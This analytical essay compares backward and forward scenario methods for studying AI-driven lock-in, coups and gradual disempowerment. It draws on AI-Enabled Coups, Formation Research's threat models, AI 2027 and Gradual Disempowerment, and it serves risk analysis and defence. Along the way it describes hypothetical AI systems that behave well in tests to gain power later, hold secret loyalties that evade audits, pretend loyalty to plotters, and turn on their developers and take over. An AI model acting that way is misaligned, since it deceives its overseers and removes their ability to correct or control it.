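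Hanson's point about competitors is stronger. To impose its values everywhere, one power has to defeat or outgrow all the others, and Hanson thought this could happen only through a sudden leap in AI capability, which he considered unlikely. Karnofsky accepts that competition might continue indefinitely but gives several ways it could end. A lead of a few months in AI might amount to centuries of scientific progress, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Forethought's essay adds that a country could lock in its own order without ruling anyone else. So lock-in doesn't require a sudden leap, although a leap would make global lock-in much easier.

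Hanson also mentions that aliens might arrive in about a billion years and compete with whoever rules the Earth. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it doesn't affect concerns about the next thousand years.

His most useful criticism for a backcaster is that MacAskill mixes two processes. Values could stop changing because somebody takes over, or because long competition selects the values that win, with nobody ruling. Karnofsky describes a version of the second in which competition fills the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. An analyst who starts from a permanent dictatorship will never find this pathway, because it leads to a different end state.

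### A backcast from one group ruling for centuries

The end state needs a precise definition, such as "for 300 years, one group and the successors it chooses have the final say over law and armed force worldwide, and nobody else can remove them." This definition concerns who rules, not which values prevail, so it includes a group that keeps changing its mind.

Three conditions must hold throughout the period, and the group could meet each of them in several ways.

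| Condition | Any of these might be enough | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Power passes only to people or machines the group has chosen | Rulers who don't die; copies of them; an AI that enforces their rules; heirs designed to agree | A law makes an AI's reading of the constitution final, and people cannot amend it |
| Nobody inside can remove the group | Machine police and soldiers; complete surveillance backed by loyal forces; a population designed to approve | Security forces can carry out an order that every human officer refuses |
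| Nobody outside the group's control can remove it | Conquest or disarmament of every rival; a world government that the group captures | One state can disable the weapons of all the others |

All the pathways include an armed force that stays obedient for generations. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with human soldiers, so rule that lasts decades does not require AI. But no one has kept a human army loyal on a world scale for 300 years. Immortality and surveillance appear in most descriptions of lock-in, but neither is part of every pathway. MacAskill points out that rulers would not need to watch citizens they had designed never to rebel. Banning surveillance would therefore close only some pathways.

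One possible pathway, traced backwards, starts two centuries into the group's rule, when machines keep order and an AI checks the machines' goals against stored originals. Earlier rulers must have given that AI its authority and abolished every procedure for taking it back. They could do so safely only if officials could no longer stage a coup, so machines had already replaced most police and soldiers. Human officers must have accepted that replacement. The earliest step is a government buying automated security systems without deciding which orders the systems should refuse, which could begin tomorrow.

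Tracing the pathway forward reveals a weak step, because the officers have every reason to object while they still hold the weapons. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that the success of a mass protest often depends on whether security forces refuse to protect the leader. The pathway needs another condition, perhaps a war that makes automation urgent, or a gradual rollout in which each unit assumes that another will remain human.

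The early years matter most because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use them to become secure for the next 20, then for 40 more, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods. After five periods, or 310 years, it has a 59% chance of still being in power. If it had a 10% chance of falling in every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be under 4%. The first decade of entrenchment is therefore another good point to intervene, and it may come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

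Good indicators are harder to find. Abolishing term limits is a strong sign that a leader will stay another decade, but a poor sign that a regime will last for centuries. *After Putin* counts thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them stayed at least another decade or died in office. Leaders have abolished term limits many times, though, and none has yet produced a permanent regime. The indicators in the table would be much rarer in futures that go well, but the first and third might appear too late for anyone to act on them. The second is probably the best, since outsiders could look for it in procurement rules and military exercises before the group had secured its position.

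### How Formation Research made its list

*Alfie Lamerton*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, describes Formation Research as a startup working on lock-in and the concentration of power. To build its first list of threat models, Lamerton, the startup's founder, looked for patterns in earlier work and also worked backwards from every undesirable lock-in that came to mind.

The earlier work and the backcast each gave seven items. The earlier work mostly concerned takeovers, for example by an AI that pursues a goal and prevents interference, or by an immortal dictator. It also included harmful ideologies and early AI designs that shape everything built later. The backcast repeated some of these items, including harmful ideologies and concentrated power, and added slower dangers. People might become too reliant on AI to manage without it, addictive AI-generated content might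 harm young people, or someone might manipulate information until one idea prevailed.

The additions are a point in backcasting's favour, since a reader of the existing literature might have missed them. But Formation Research lists them without the intermediate steps, and some don't clearly lead to lock-in. Addictive videos could harm a whole generation, but the next might ban them, as later generations restricted smoking. A pathway from addictive videos to a condition lasting centuries would have to explain why nobody could or would ban them.

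Formation Research worries most about lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent and widespread. It ranks scenarios by severity, likelihood and how soon they might happen, and reduces the earlier thinkers' ideas to four basic threat models:

- An autonomous AI pursues a goal and prevents anyone from interfering.
- A malevolent person, made immortal by AI or copied into software, imposes a lock-in.
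- A group with enough power settles some feature of the world by majority, natural selection or war.
- Ideologies hostile to reason block intellectual or moral progress, or lead to a bad future by accident.

Most of the slower dangers from the backcast are missing from these four. Several appear in a chart Lamerton published in 2026, which lists mechanisms and possible interventions for each pathway.

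| Pathway in the 2026 chart | Mechanism | Example of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to an AI that seeks power | The AI behaves well in tests because that helps it later | Safety tests and limits on what the AI can do |
| AI-enabled coup | AI systems are secretly loyal to one person | Audits for hidden loyalties |
| War between great powers | The winner becomes the world's only centre of power | Human control of weapons; tools that help states cooperate |
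| Democratic backsliding | Recommendation systems reward attention over accuracy | Systems that rank content by other aims |
| A few AI companies dominate | Automation cuts people off from income | Advance commitments to share very large profits |
| AI companies gain political power | They spend money to influence elections and laws | Rules on their political activity |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions come to rely on AI instead of people | Public reporting of where AI replaces human influence |

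Lamerton also ranks the areas by how neglected they are among AI safety researchers. The ranking helps someone choose a project, but it doesn't show which pathway is most likely, and the chart gives no probabilities. Lamerton calls the taxonomy somewhat arbitrary and expects pathways to combine. For example, weakened democratic institutions could make a coup easier.

The backcast only partly guided Formation Research's choice of project. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* (2026), Lamerton writes that "backchaining", or reasoning back from a goal, helped identify what kinds of intervention to look for. The project itself came from a paper by Forethought and conversations with people working on the problem.

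### The pathway a reader noticed

One reader of the chart thought it had missed the most important pathway short of extinction. Developers might align an AI, meaning that it does what they intend, but give it the wrong values, and it might then impose those values on civilisation permanently. The result could be a pleasant world that is much worse than it might have been, or a moral catastrophe in which people live well while other beings suffer for their convenience, like factory farming on a vast scale. Lamerton agreed that this was an important category.

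The chart includes alignment to bad values only as a mechanism behind a coup. It leaves out the version in which nobody seizes power and almost everyone approves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides permanent dystopias into those that nobody wants but nobody can escape, those that a small group enforces, and those that people want because they are mistaken. Gradual disempowerment and domination by a few companies could lead to the first kind, and coups and wars to the second. Democratic backsliding, which in the chart includes capture by an ideology, comes closest to the third, but it still involves a visible failure of politics.

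A desired dystopia is easy to overlook because it has no villain and its inhabitants would be content. Asking people which futures they fear is also unlikely to reveal it, since the analysts might share its flaw. A more systematic check would require at least one pathway for each type in an outside classification such as Ord's.

The same reader questioned whether concentrated power is always bad, since one powerful AI with good values might be better than several competing AIs that torture copies of each other's owners as leverage. Lamerton agreed that it may not always be bad, but replied that the work focuses on the worst outcomes, which are easier to identify than good ones.

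### Who decides which futures are undesirable

Analysts of lock-in have to make a moral judgment about which outcomes are undesirable before they can begin, and that judgment affects the pathways they find. Engineers seldom have this problem, because they seldom disagree that a reactor meltdown is bad. MacAskill, for example, describes treaties that AGI systems could enforce indefinitely. An analyst who most fears nuclear war would probably classify such a treaty as an intervention, while one who most fears a world government would classify it as a pathway to lock-in.

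Formation Research counts a lock-in as oppressive if it suppresses freedom, opportunity or the continued evolution of culture, but these criteria don't settle such disputes. A permanent ban on slavery would prevent culture from evolving in one direction, though few people would call it oppressive. But a slaveholding society that had permanently fixed its own values would have thought it was protecting something good.

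Some lock-ins might be desirable. Karnofsky finds lock-in scary by default but suggests permanent protection of human rights could be an exception. Formation Research proposes preventing extinction, never banning criticism, and preserving competition. The rule against banning criticism has the strongest case, because criticism helps people find their other mistakes. Permanent competition is more doubtful if Hanson is right that competition could decide which values survive.

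MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His book proposes a long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity stays safe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce this pause could make its own values permanent, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk. The objection is serious because such an authority would meet several of the conditions in the backcast. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against aiming for any specific utopia because locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them.

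Analysts could reduce their dependence on one set of values by asking people with opposing politics to describe the permanent order each most fears, then backcasting from every description. The rulers would differ, but every pathway would probably include the loss of any way to remove them or change their rules. That shared step would be a good one to guard against. Not everybody would be persuaded, because, as MacAskill notes, people sure of their values may think it reckless to leave the future open to their opponents.

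## AI-enabled coups traced back from a seizure of power

A group that wants to rule for centuries must first take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI it describes would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could run robots good enough to replace soldiers. The paper identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters.

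"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from what AI may be able to do and works forward to how somebody could misuse it. Its argument is easier to check by working backward from a seizure of power, because the reader then has to explain at each step how the plotters got past the people who usually stop them.

### The people a coup depends on

In the final outcome, a small group rules a country without any legitimate claim to power. Just before the group took power, nobody who could have stopped it did. Some soldiers must have obeyed it while the rest stood aside. In the weeks after the seizure, officials must have carried out its orders and workers must have kept the economy running.

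Any of these people might refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that soldiers often disobey orders to assist in coups. They also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals alerted the public, and Nixon resigned within ten months. If obedient AI replaced such officials, there would be no refusals to obstruct an order or alert the public to it.

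The next step back is to ask how a group could do without these people. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: the group could replace them with AI systems that openly obey it, secretly control AI systems that others trust, or gain capabilities nobody else can match.

### Three risk factors and their safeguards

Davidson and colleagues call the first "singular loyalty". In one of their scenarios, a government buys robots to replace soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots therefore obey illegal orders. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the government buys the robots, and Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters begin by seeking much more moderate power.

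The matching safeguards are to train AI systems to follow the law, and to divide command so that no single person directs enough machines to stage a coup. The first is difficult because a robot that judges legality for itself must sometimes refuse an officer who insists an order is lawful, and armies may not want such robots. A leader might also find a legal loophole that human soldiers would dismiss but a machine that applies the law literally would accept.

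The second risk factor is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its owner but serves someone else, most likely an executive of the company that made it. Because AI systems increasingly help design their successors, an army that inspects only the finished product may do so too late. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine AI companies' models and training data, and security rules that also bind senior executives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports examining training data, because monitoring the data worked reliably in its experiments, while testing models from the outside detected little.

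The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a system their company has not released. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company might have computers capable of 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-level workers.

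Because machines can run around the clock, even the lowest figure would equal about 5 million people, compared with roughly 20 million who do research and development worldwide. That would be a very large workforce for one person, but the claim that it would exceed the whole world's current work on weapons, hacking and strategy "by orders of magnitude" depends on the higher figures. The proposed safeguard is to share such capabilities with the public where that is safe, and otherwise with auditors, legislators from several parties and many of the company's employees.

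As with the town's water supply, it helps to check which pathways each safeguard would leave open.

| Route to a coup | Does dividing command stop it? | Does buying from several suppliers stop it? | Does sharing advanced AI stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army's machines put one leader's orders first | Yes, if the commanders are independent | No, if every supplier accepts the same rule | No, the leader's power comes from the office |
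| The army's machines secretly serve an outsider | No | Often, if the suppliers are truly separate | It helps auditors to find the problem |
| Someone hacks the army's machines | No | It helps if the machines have different flaws | It helps defenders to fix the flaws first |
| Someone secretly builds a robot army | No | No | It helps others to notice or respond |
| An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks on power | No | No | It helps opponents to compete |

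None of these safeguards covers every route. Sharing advanced AI helps against more routes than any other safeguard, but it does little about the first, where the leader already has legal authority over the army. Keeping autonomous machines out of the army would block only the first three of the five routes.

Having several suppliers can also protect an army less than it appears to. Suppose a plotter needs to control two of an army's three suppliers, and each independently has a 2% chance of having built a hidden loyalty to the plotter into its products. The chance that at least two have done so is about 0.12%, compared with 2% for an army with one supplier. But Davidson and colleagues warn that all the contractors may need the leading company's AI to stay competitive. If a hidden loyalty in that AI spread to all their products, the risk would return to about 2%.

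Counterbalancing is the practice of dividing armed forces to make seizing power harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for the loss of civilian control, argues that dividing AI systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. An army with three AI suppliers would not meet this condition if all three rented the same data centres.

### Checking the steps against past coups

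Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some staged by very small forces. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

These cases show that a few soldiers can be enough to seize power, but not how often they succeed. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, the political scientists who compiled the data behind the total, recorded about as many failed attempts as successful ones. Gabon is also a weaker example than it seems, because French troops restored M'Ba within days. Davidson and colleagues date that coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964.

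Small coups have succeeded because other soldiers feared bloodshed, did not know what was happening, or thought the plotters had popular support. Plotters may therefore need the rest of the army to hesitate more than they need it to help. In another of the scenarios, officers use an old bluff on far more people by hacking an AI adviser that most of the military uses, which then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

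However, bluffing works on people who are frightened or confused. Machines that reliably followed the law might intervene immediately, so careful automation could make some coups harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also points out that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from cases | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
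| A few armed people can seize a state | Over 200 successful coups, a few with 150 soldiers or fewer | That this could happen in a mature democracy |
| Refusals restrain leaders | Soldiers and officials who disobeyed | That AI will replace enough of them, and will obey |
| Elected leaders can weaken checks from within | Venezuela, Hungary and Poland | That AI would let them finish the job |
| Secret loyalties can escape detection | Laboratory demonstrations | That they would survive military vetting |
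| A company can build an army in secret | None | Nearly everything |

For the last step, Davidson and colleagues offer only an analogy with Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer territory. Thousands of firms shared that lead, but a few people might control an industry run by AI. They acknowledge that anyone building a private army today would be noticed and stopped.

The claim about established democracies is also extrapolation, but it has a plausible mechanism. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there respect democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots would do so only if someone trained them to. Even with human soldiers, a long democratic record does not fully protect against a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where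 the armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule in September 1973. The coup happened even though President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier.

### Why a coup is not yet lock-in

The plotters in Gabon lost power almost at once, and Dahomey had two more successful coups by the end of 1972. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, governed for 19 years and left at the end of his last permitted term. To make their rule permanent, plotters who used AI would also have to control the succession and prevent anyone at home or abroad from removing them.

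AI would make some of this easier, since strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their power if machines could do the strikers' jobs. But the plotters would have to stay united and keep control of the AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that plotters might unknowingly use AI that only pretends to share their aims and could later take power for itself.

How plotters seize power affects how long their regime is likely to last. If they used an army of loyal machines, they would already have much of the domestic security they needed. If they succeeded through propaganda or a bluff, they would still depend on human soldiers afterwards, so their regime would be easier to overthrow.

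Plotters who seized one country would still be far from secure against foreign powers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. But Davidson and colleagues argue that rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance, and a coup there could then eventually put the plotters in control of the rest of the world.

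*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, by the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), explains why AI subordinates would appeal to rulers. Dictators have usually chosen loyal subordinates over capable ones, because the generals who win wars are also the best placed to start a coup. That choice makes their governments incompetent. AI might let them monitor capable subordinates more closely or replace them altogether. Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a king merges with the machinery of the capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams then begin to conspire. A ruler whose AI subordinates only pretended to be loyal would be in much the same position.

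### Competition between AI developers

If several companies have similarly capable AI, none might gain the lead that a coup seems to require. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project. But they argue that rising costs or government centralisation could reduce the number of projects, and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research.

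Competition among AI companies is poor protection against a coup by a head of state, though it is good protection against one by a company executive. A head of state does not need the best AI, and could buy from several competing companies as long as their robots put the leader's orders before the law. Competition between countries may even add to the danger by pushing armies to deploy robots before anyone has settled whom the robots should obey.

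Later estimates also put more of the risk on governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company executive add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

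These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If the chance of that were 50%, such futures would contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The estimates are partly gut feeling, as nonplus acknowledges, and thinking through the routes in detail may have made those routes seem more likely. Past coups cannot provide a better estimate, because none of the plotters had AI of this kind. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, but argue that the danger is serious enough to guard against.

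In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, which would have to defeat or capture an army. The objection also applies to a company executive, but much less to a head of state, who already commands an army.

AI could also strengthen democracy. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against evidence and the politicians' past statements. This might slow an elected leader who is dismantling checks on power, though it would help little once obedient robots controlled the capital.

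### Can a leader remove the safeguards?

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might be able to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts.

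The first of these replies looks less secure after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A government that dislikes one company's limits can switch to another supplier, so contract terms restrain it only if the main suppliers insist on similar ones.

Outside oversight has also fallen short of what Davidson and colleagues proposed. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Boards can restrain executives, but they often depend on those executives for information, which is a serious weakness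 if the auditors are looking for a system that secretly serves the person in charge.

Even strong safeguards against coups could fail to prevent a future in which elections continue but a handful of oligarchs make the important decisions, a scenario Hadshar has since described to 80,000 Hours.

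## The same dangers traced forwards from the present

An analyst who starts from a coup already knows that somebody seized power, but one who reasons forwards from the present does not know who will be to blame, or whether anyone will be. Two forward accounts of AI describe quite different dangers. One is a story, with dates, in which AI systems deliberately take over. The other is an argument that people could lose their influence without anyone intending it.

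### A story written one period at a time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI, much of it month by month. The team, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and wrote another the same way. They were not aiming for any particular outcome.

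In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their newest model is working against them, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down, even though China is only two months behind. In the ending the team wrote first, OpenBrain keeps racing. AI systems come to run government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

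A backcaster might well have listed "the company ignores its safety team" as a step. Writing forwards also gave the company a motive for doing so, because the theft several months earlier had made any pause look like handing the lead to China.

The team then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too sure of disaster. Because its outcome was fixed, this branch was partly a backcast, though from a future the team wanted. They tried for some time to write a version in which success did not depend on a two- or three-month pause being long enough to make AI safe, but they could not make the international politics of a longer pause seem realistic. A plan for a longer pause therefore needs work there, though their difficulty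 does not prove that such a pause is impossible.

The team also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments, companies and AI systems. These exercises suit working forwards from the present because players can refuse to act as the planned story requires. The team still chose what to keep, so the story is not a representative sample of possible futures.

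Lifland describes a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely event would write three uneventful years, even though the chance of at least one extraordinary event in that time is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more wild events. Backcasting avoids the problem only for the event it starts from.

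### Scoring the dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the story, checked its first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Measures such as revenue and computing power had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule.

Dividing the story's timeline by a score of this kind gives new dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year began 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, 21 months becomes about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the process would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

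The individual results varied widely. The authors had expected the best score on a well-known coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. In the story, the leading company was 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, but the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, estimated the real lead at two months at most. The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. The 15 predictions have a mean score of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors reasonably preferred to average by category.

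In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the score to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the change in the list. They also recorded some clear misses. In the story's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI.

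The authors' own forecasts moved in both directions.

| Date | Progress compared with the story | Authors' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Publication | 2027 is the likeliest single year for AGI, though their median dates are later |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | No new score | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028 |
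| August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead on one measure | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The much larger change in November followed a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level the story reaches five months later. They now expect the 2027 date to hold unless people deliberately slow development.

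However, METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Applying the same 80% to those limits gives a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The jump from "behind" in August to "ahead" in November also shows that a single number summarises progress poorly, especially when progress is expected to accelerate in the story.

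The authors graded their own predictions, but outsiders can check many of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts and rated the story among the most accurate. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's overall figure of 70–90% comes from the authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

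Nobody could score most of the pathways in the lock-in and coup cases this way, because they have no dates. For example, a pathway in which an army buys obedient robots and its leader later misuses them has no schedule to check against events. A dated story can turn out to be wrong within months, so its writers can correct their expectations while there is still time to act.

Even so, a good score does not make the story's ending more likely than its alternative. The two endings share every event until autumn 2027, so events in 2025 and 2026 can't favour either. Correctly predicting revenue is also weak evidence about whether a future AI will turn on its developers. Lifland gives the AI's particular goals in the story only about a 10% or 20% chance, and each further detail makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing.

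### Losing influence without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what could happen if AI improves in small steps and no AI system plots against anyone. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people openly influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work, and those that neglect basic human needs have eventually collapsed. The researchers think this dependence is easy to underrate because every society has had it.

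For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. If AI did nearly all mental work better than people, workers would have few other tasks to move to. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes machines even more attractive to employers.

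People might still grow richer for a time, perhaps through shares or government payments, while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Total output could grow throughout, so people watching the usual economic statistics would get little warning.

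Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken people's incomes, politics and shared culture at the same time. That would make it harder for people to protect their incomes through politics, or their politics through a shared culture.

| System | What ties it to people now | What AI could change | Effect on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn wages and spend them | Companies stop needing workers | Companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion |
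| State | Governments need people's work and taxes | AI companies pay most of the tax | Governments have less reason to protect incomes, and can use AI to shape culture |
| Culture | People make art and keep each other company | Machines do much of both | People find it harder to unite behind limits on AI |

The strength of this feedback matters a great deal. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and each of those costs them another *b* points of economic influence. If *a* × *b* is less than 1, an initial economic loss eventually grows to:

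total loss = initial loss ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points grows to about 13 and stops. With both at 0.9, it grows to about 53. If the product of *a* and *b* reaches 1, the loss continues until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the feedback exists, but they do not estimate its strength, which we would need to know to tell whether the drift would stop by itself.

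### Objections to the drift

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Their argument does need AI to become better than people at nearly everything, since people who remained essential to a few industries could still strike. But it would still hold if progress paused for several years, because companies would keep adopting the AI they already had. A permanent halt would be a much more serious problem. Progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect one soon, although governments could impose one.

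Another objection is that people with obedient AI could ask it what was going wrong and how to stop it. That would help them notice the drift, but any company that acted alone to stop it would still lose out. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift.

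Governments funded by oil revenue offer a partial test of the claim about taxes. Some are brutal dictatorships, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a change in the source of a government's revenue. But Norway still needed Norwegians to serve as its officials, police and soldiers, so its example provides little evidence about a state that needs neither people's taxes nor their work.

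### Does working backwards require a culprit?

Backcasters may overlook drift of this kind. In threatcasting, groups work out what the attacker needs, so every scenario has an attacker. RAND concluded that AI would need the objective of causing extinction to cause it. Mitchell and colleagues also found that treating an outcome as certain draws people towards particular incidents, whereas a slow loss of influence consists mostly of general conditions.

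However, several of the backward analyses found dangers that nobody intended. Fault trees include many failures caused by worn parts and forgotten maintenance. Formation Research's backcast identified overreliance on AI. Meta leaves most slow harms out of its framework, but its work on loss of control identified people's declining ability to oversee AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a pathway in which many separate actors unintentionally put people out of work until they cannot afford to live. This is a weaker counterexample because the pathway follows an existing account of gradual disempowerment.

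Scenarios written forwards from the present can also have culprits. *AI 2027* has Chinese spies and an AI that secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. These culprits may be there partly because *AI 2027* is a story. Stories need characters, and the team wanted one that people would read to the end, as AXRP's interview with Lifland shows.

The wording of the end state probably matters more than whether the analyst reasons backwards or forwards. An analyst who starts from "a dictator rules permanently" has already assumed a culprit. Suppose the end state is instead "most people want to change what governments and companies do, and permanently cannot." Just before that, no strike, boycott or vote could have hurt any institution enough to force it to change. Earlier still, governments must have come to rely on taxes from AI, and companies must have begun selling mainly to one another.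 Before that, each had replaced its staff because its rivals were doing so. No one in this chain plots the outcome, and it could begin with a law firm that stops hiring trainees.

This backcast is easy to write after reading Kulveit and colleagues. It shows that working backwards can identify the drift, but analysts might not have found it this way without the paper.

### One goal in four possible Europes

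Analysts can also use both directions together. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, tried this in a project on Europe's fresh water in 2050. About 30 people attended each of the main workshops, half of them project experts and half from business, government, science and campaign groups. They first built four forward scenarios:

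- In Economy First, markets and trade spread while inequality causes unrest.
- In Fortress Europe, repeated crises lead Europe to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency.
- In Policy Rules, European policy slowly fails until severe climate change revives public support for it.
- In Sustainability Eventually, power moves to local networks and people learn to use less water.

In January 2010, they met in Paris to work backwards from one goal, the sustainable management, supply and use of water. Four groups each treated one scenario as fixed, as if they could not influence the wider world. They listed obstacles and opportunities, set milestones and proposed actions, producing 243 items in total. The organisers and participants then looked for items that would hold in all four scenarios, and called these robust.

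Kok and colleagues found 15 robust items, more than the organisers had expected. These included water pricing and other economic measures, early warning of floods, and campaigns to raise awareness. Only the awareness campaigns emerged from all three methods used to identify robust items. At least three of the 15 were conditions, such as a lack of money, rather than actions. Kok and colleagues concede that none seems fully robust, because the groups disagreed about who should act, when, and with whose money. All four groups wanted investment in technology, for example, but had very different technologies in mind.

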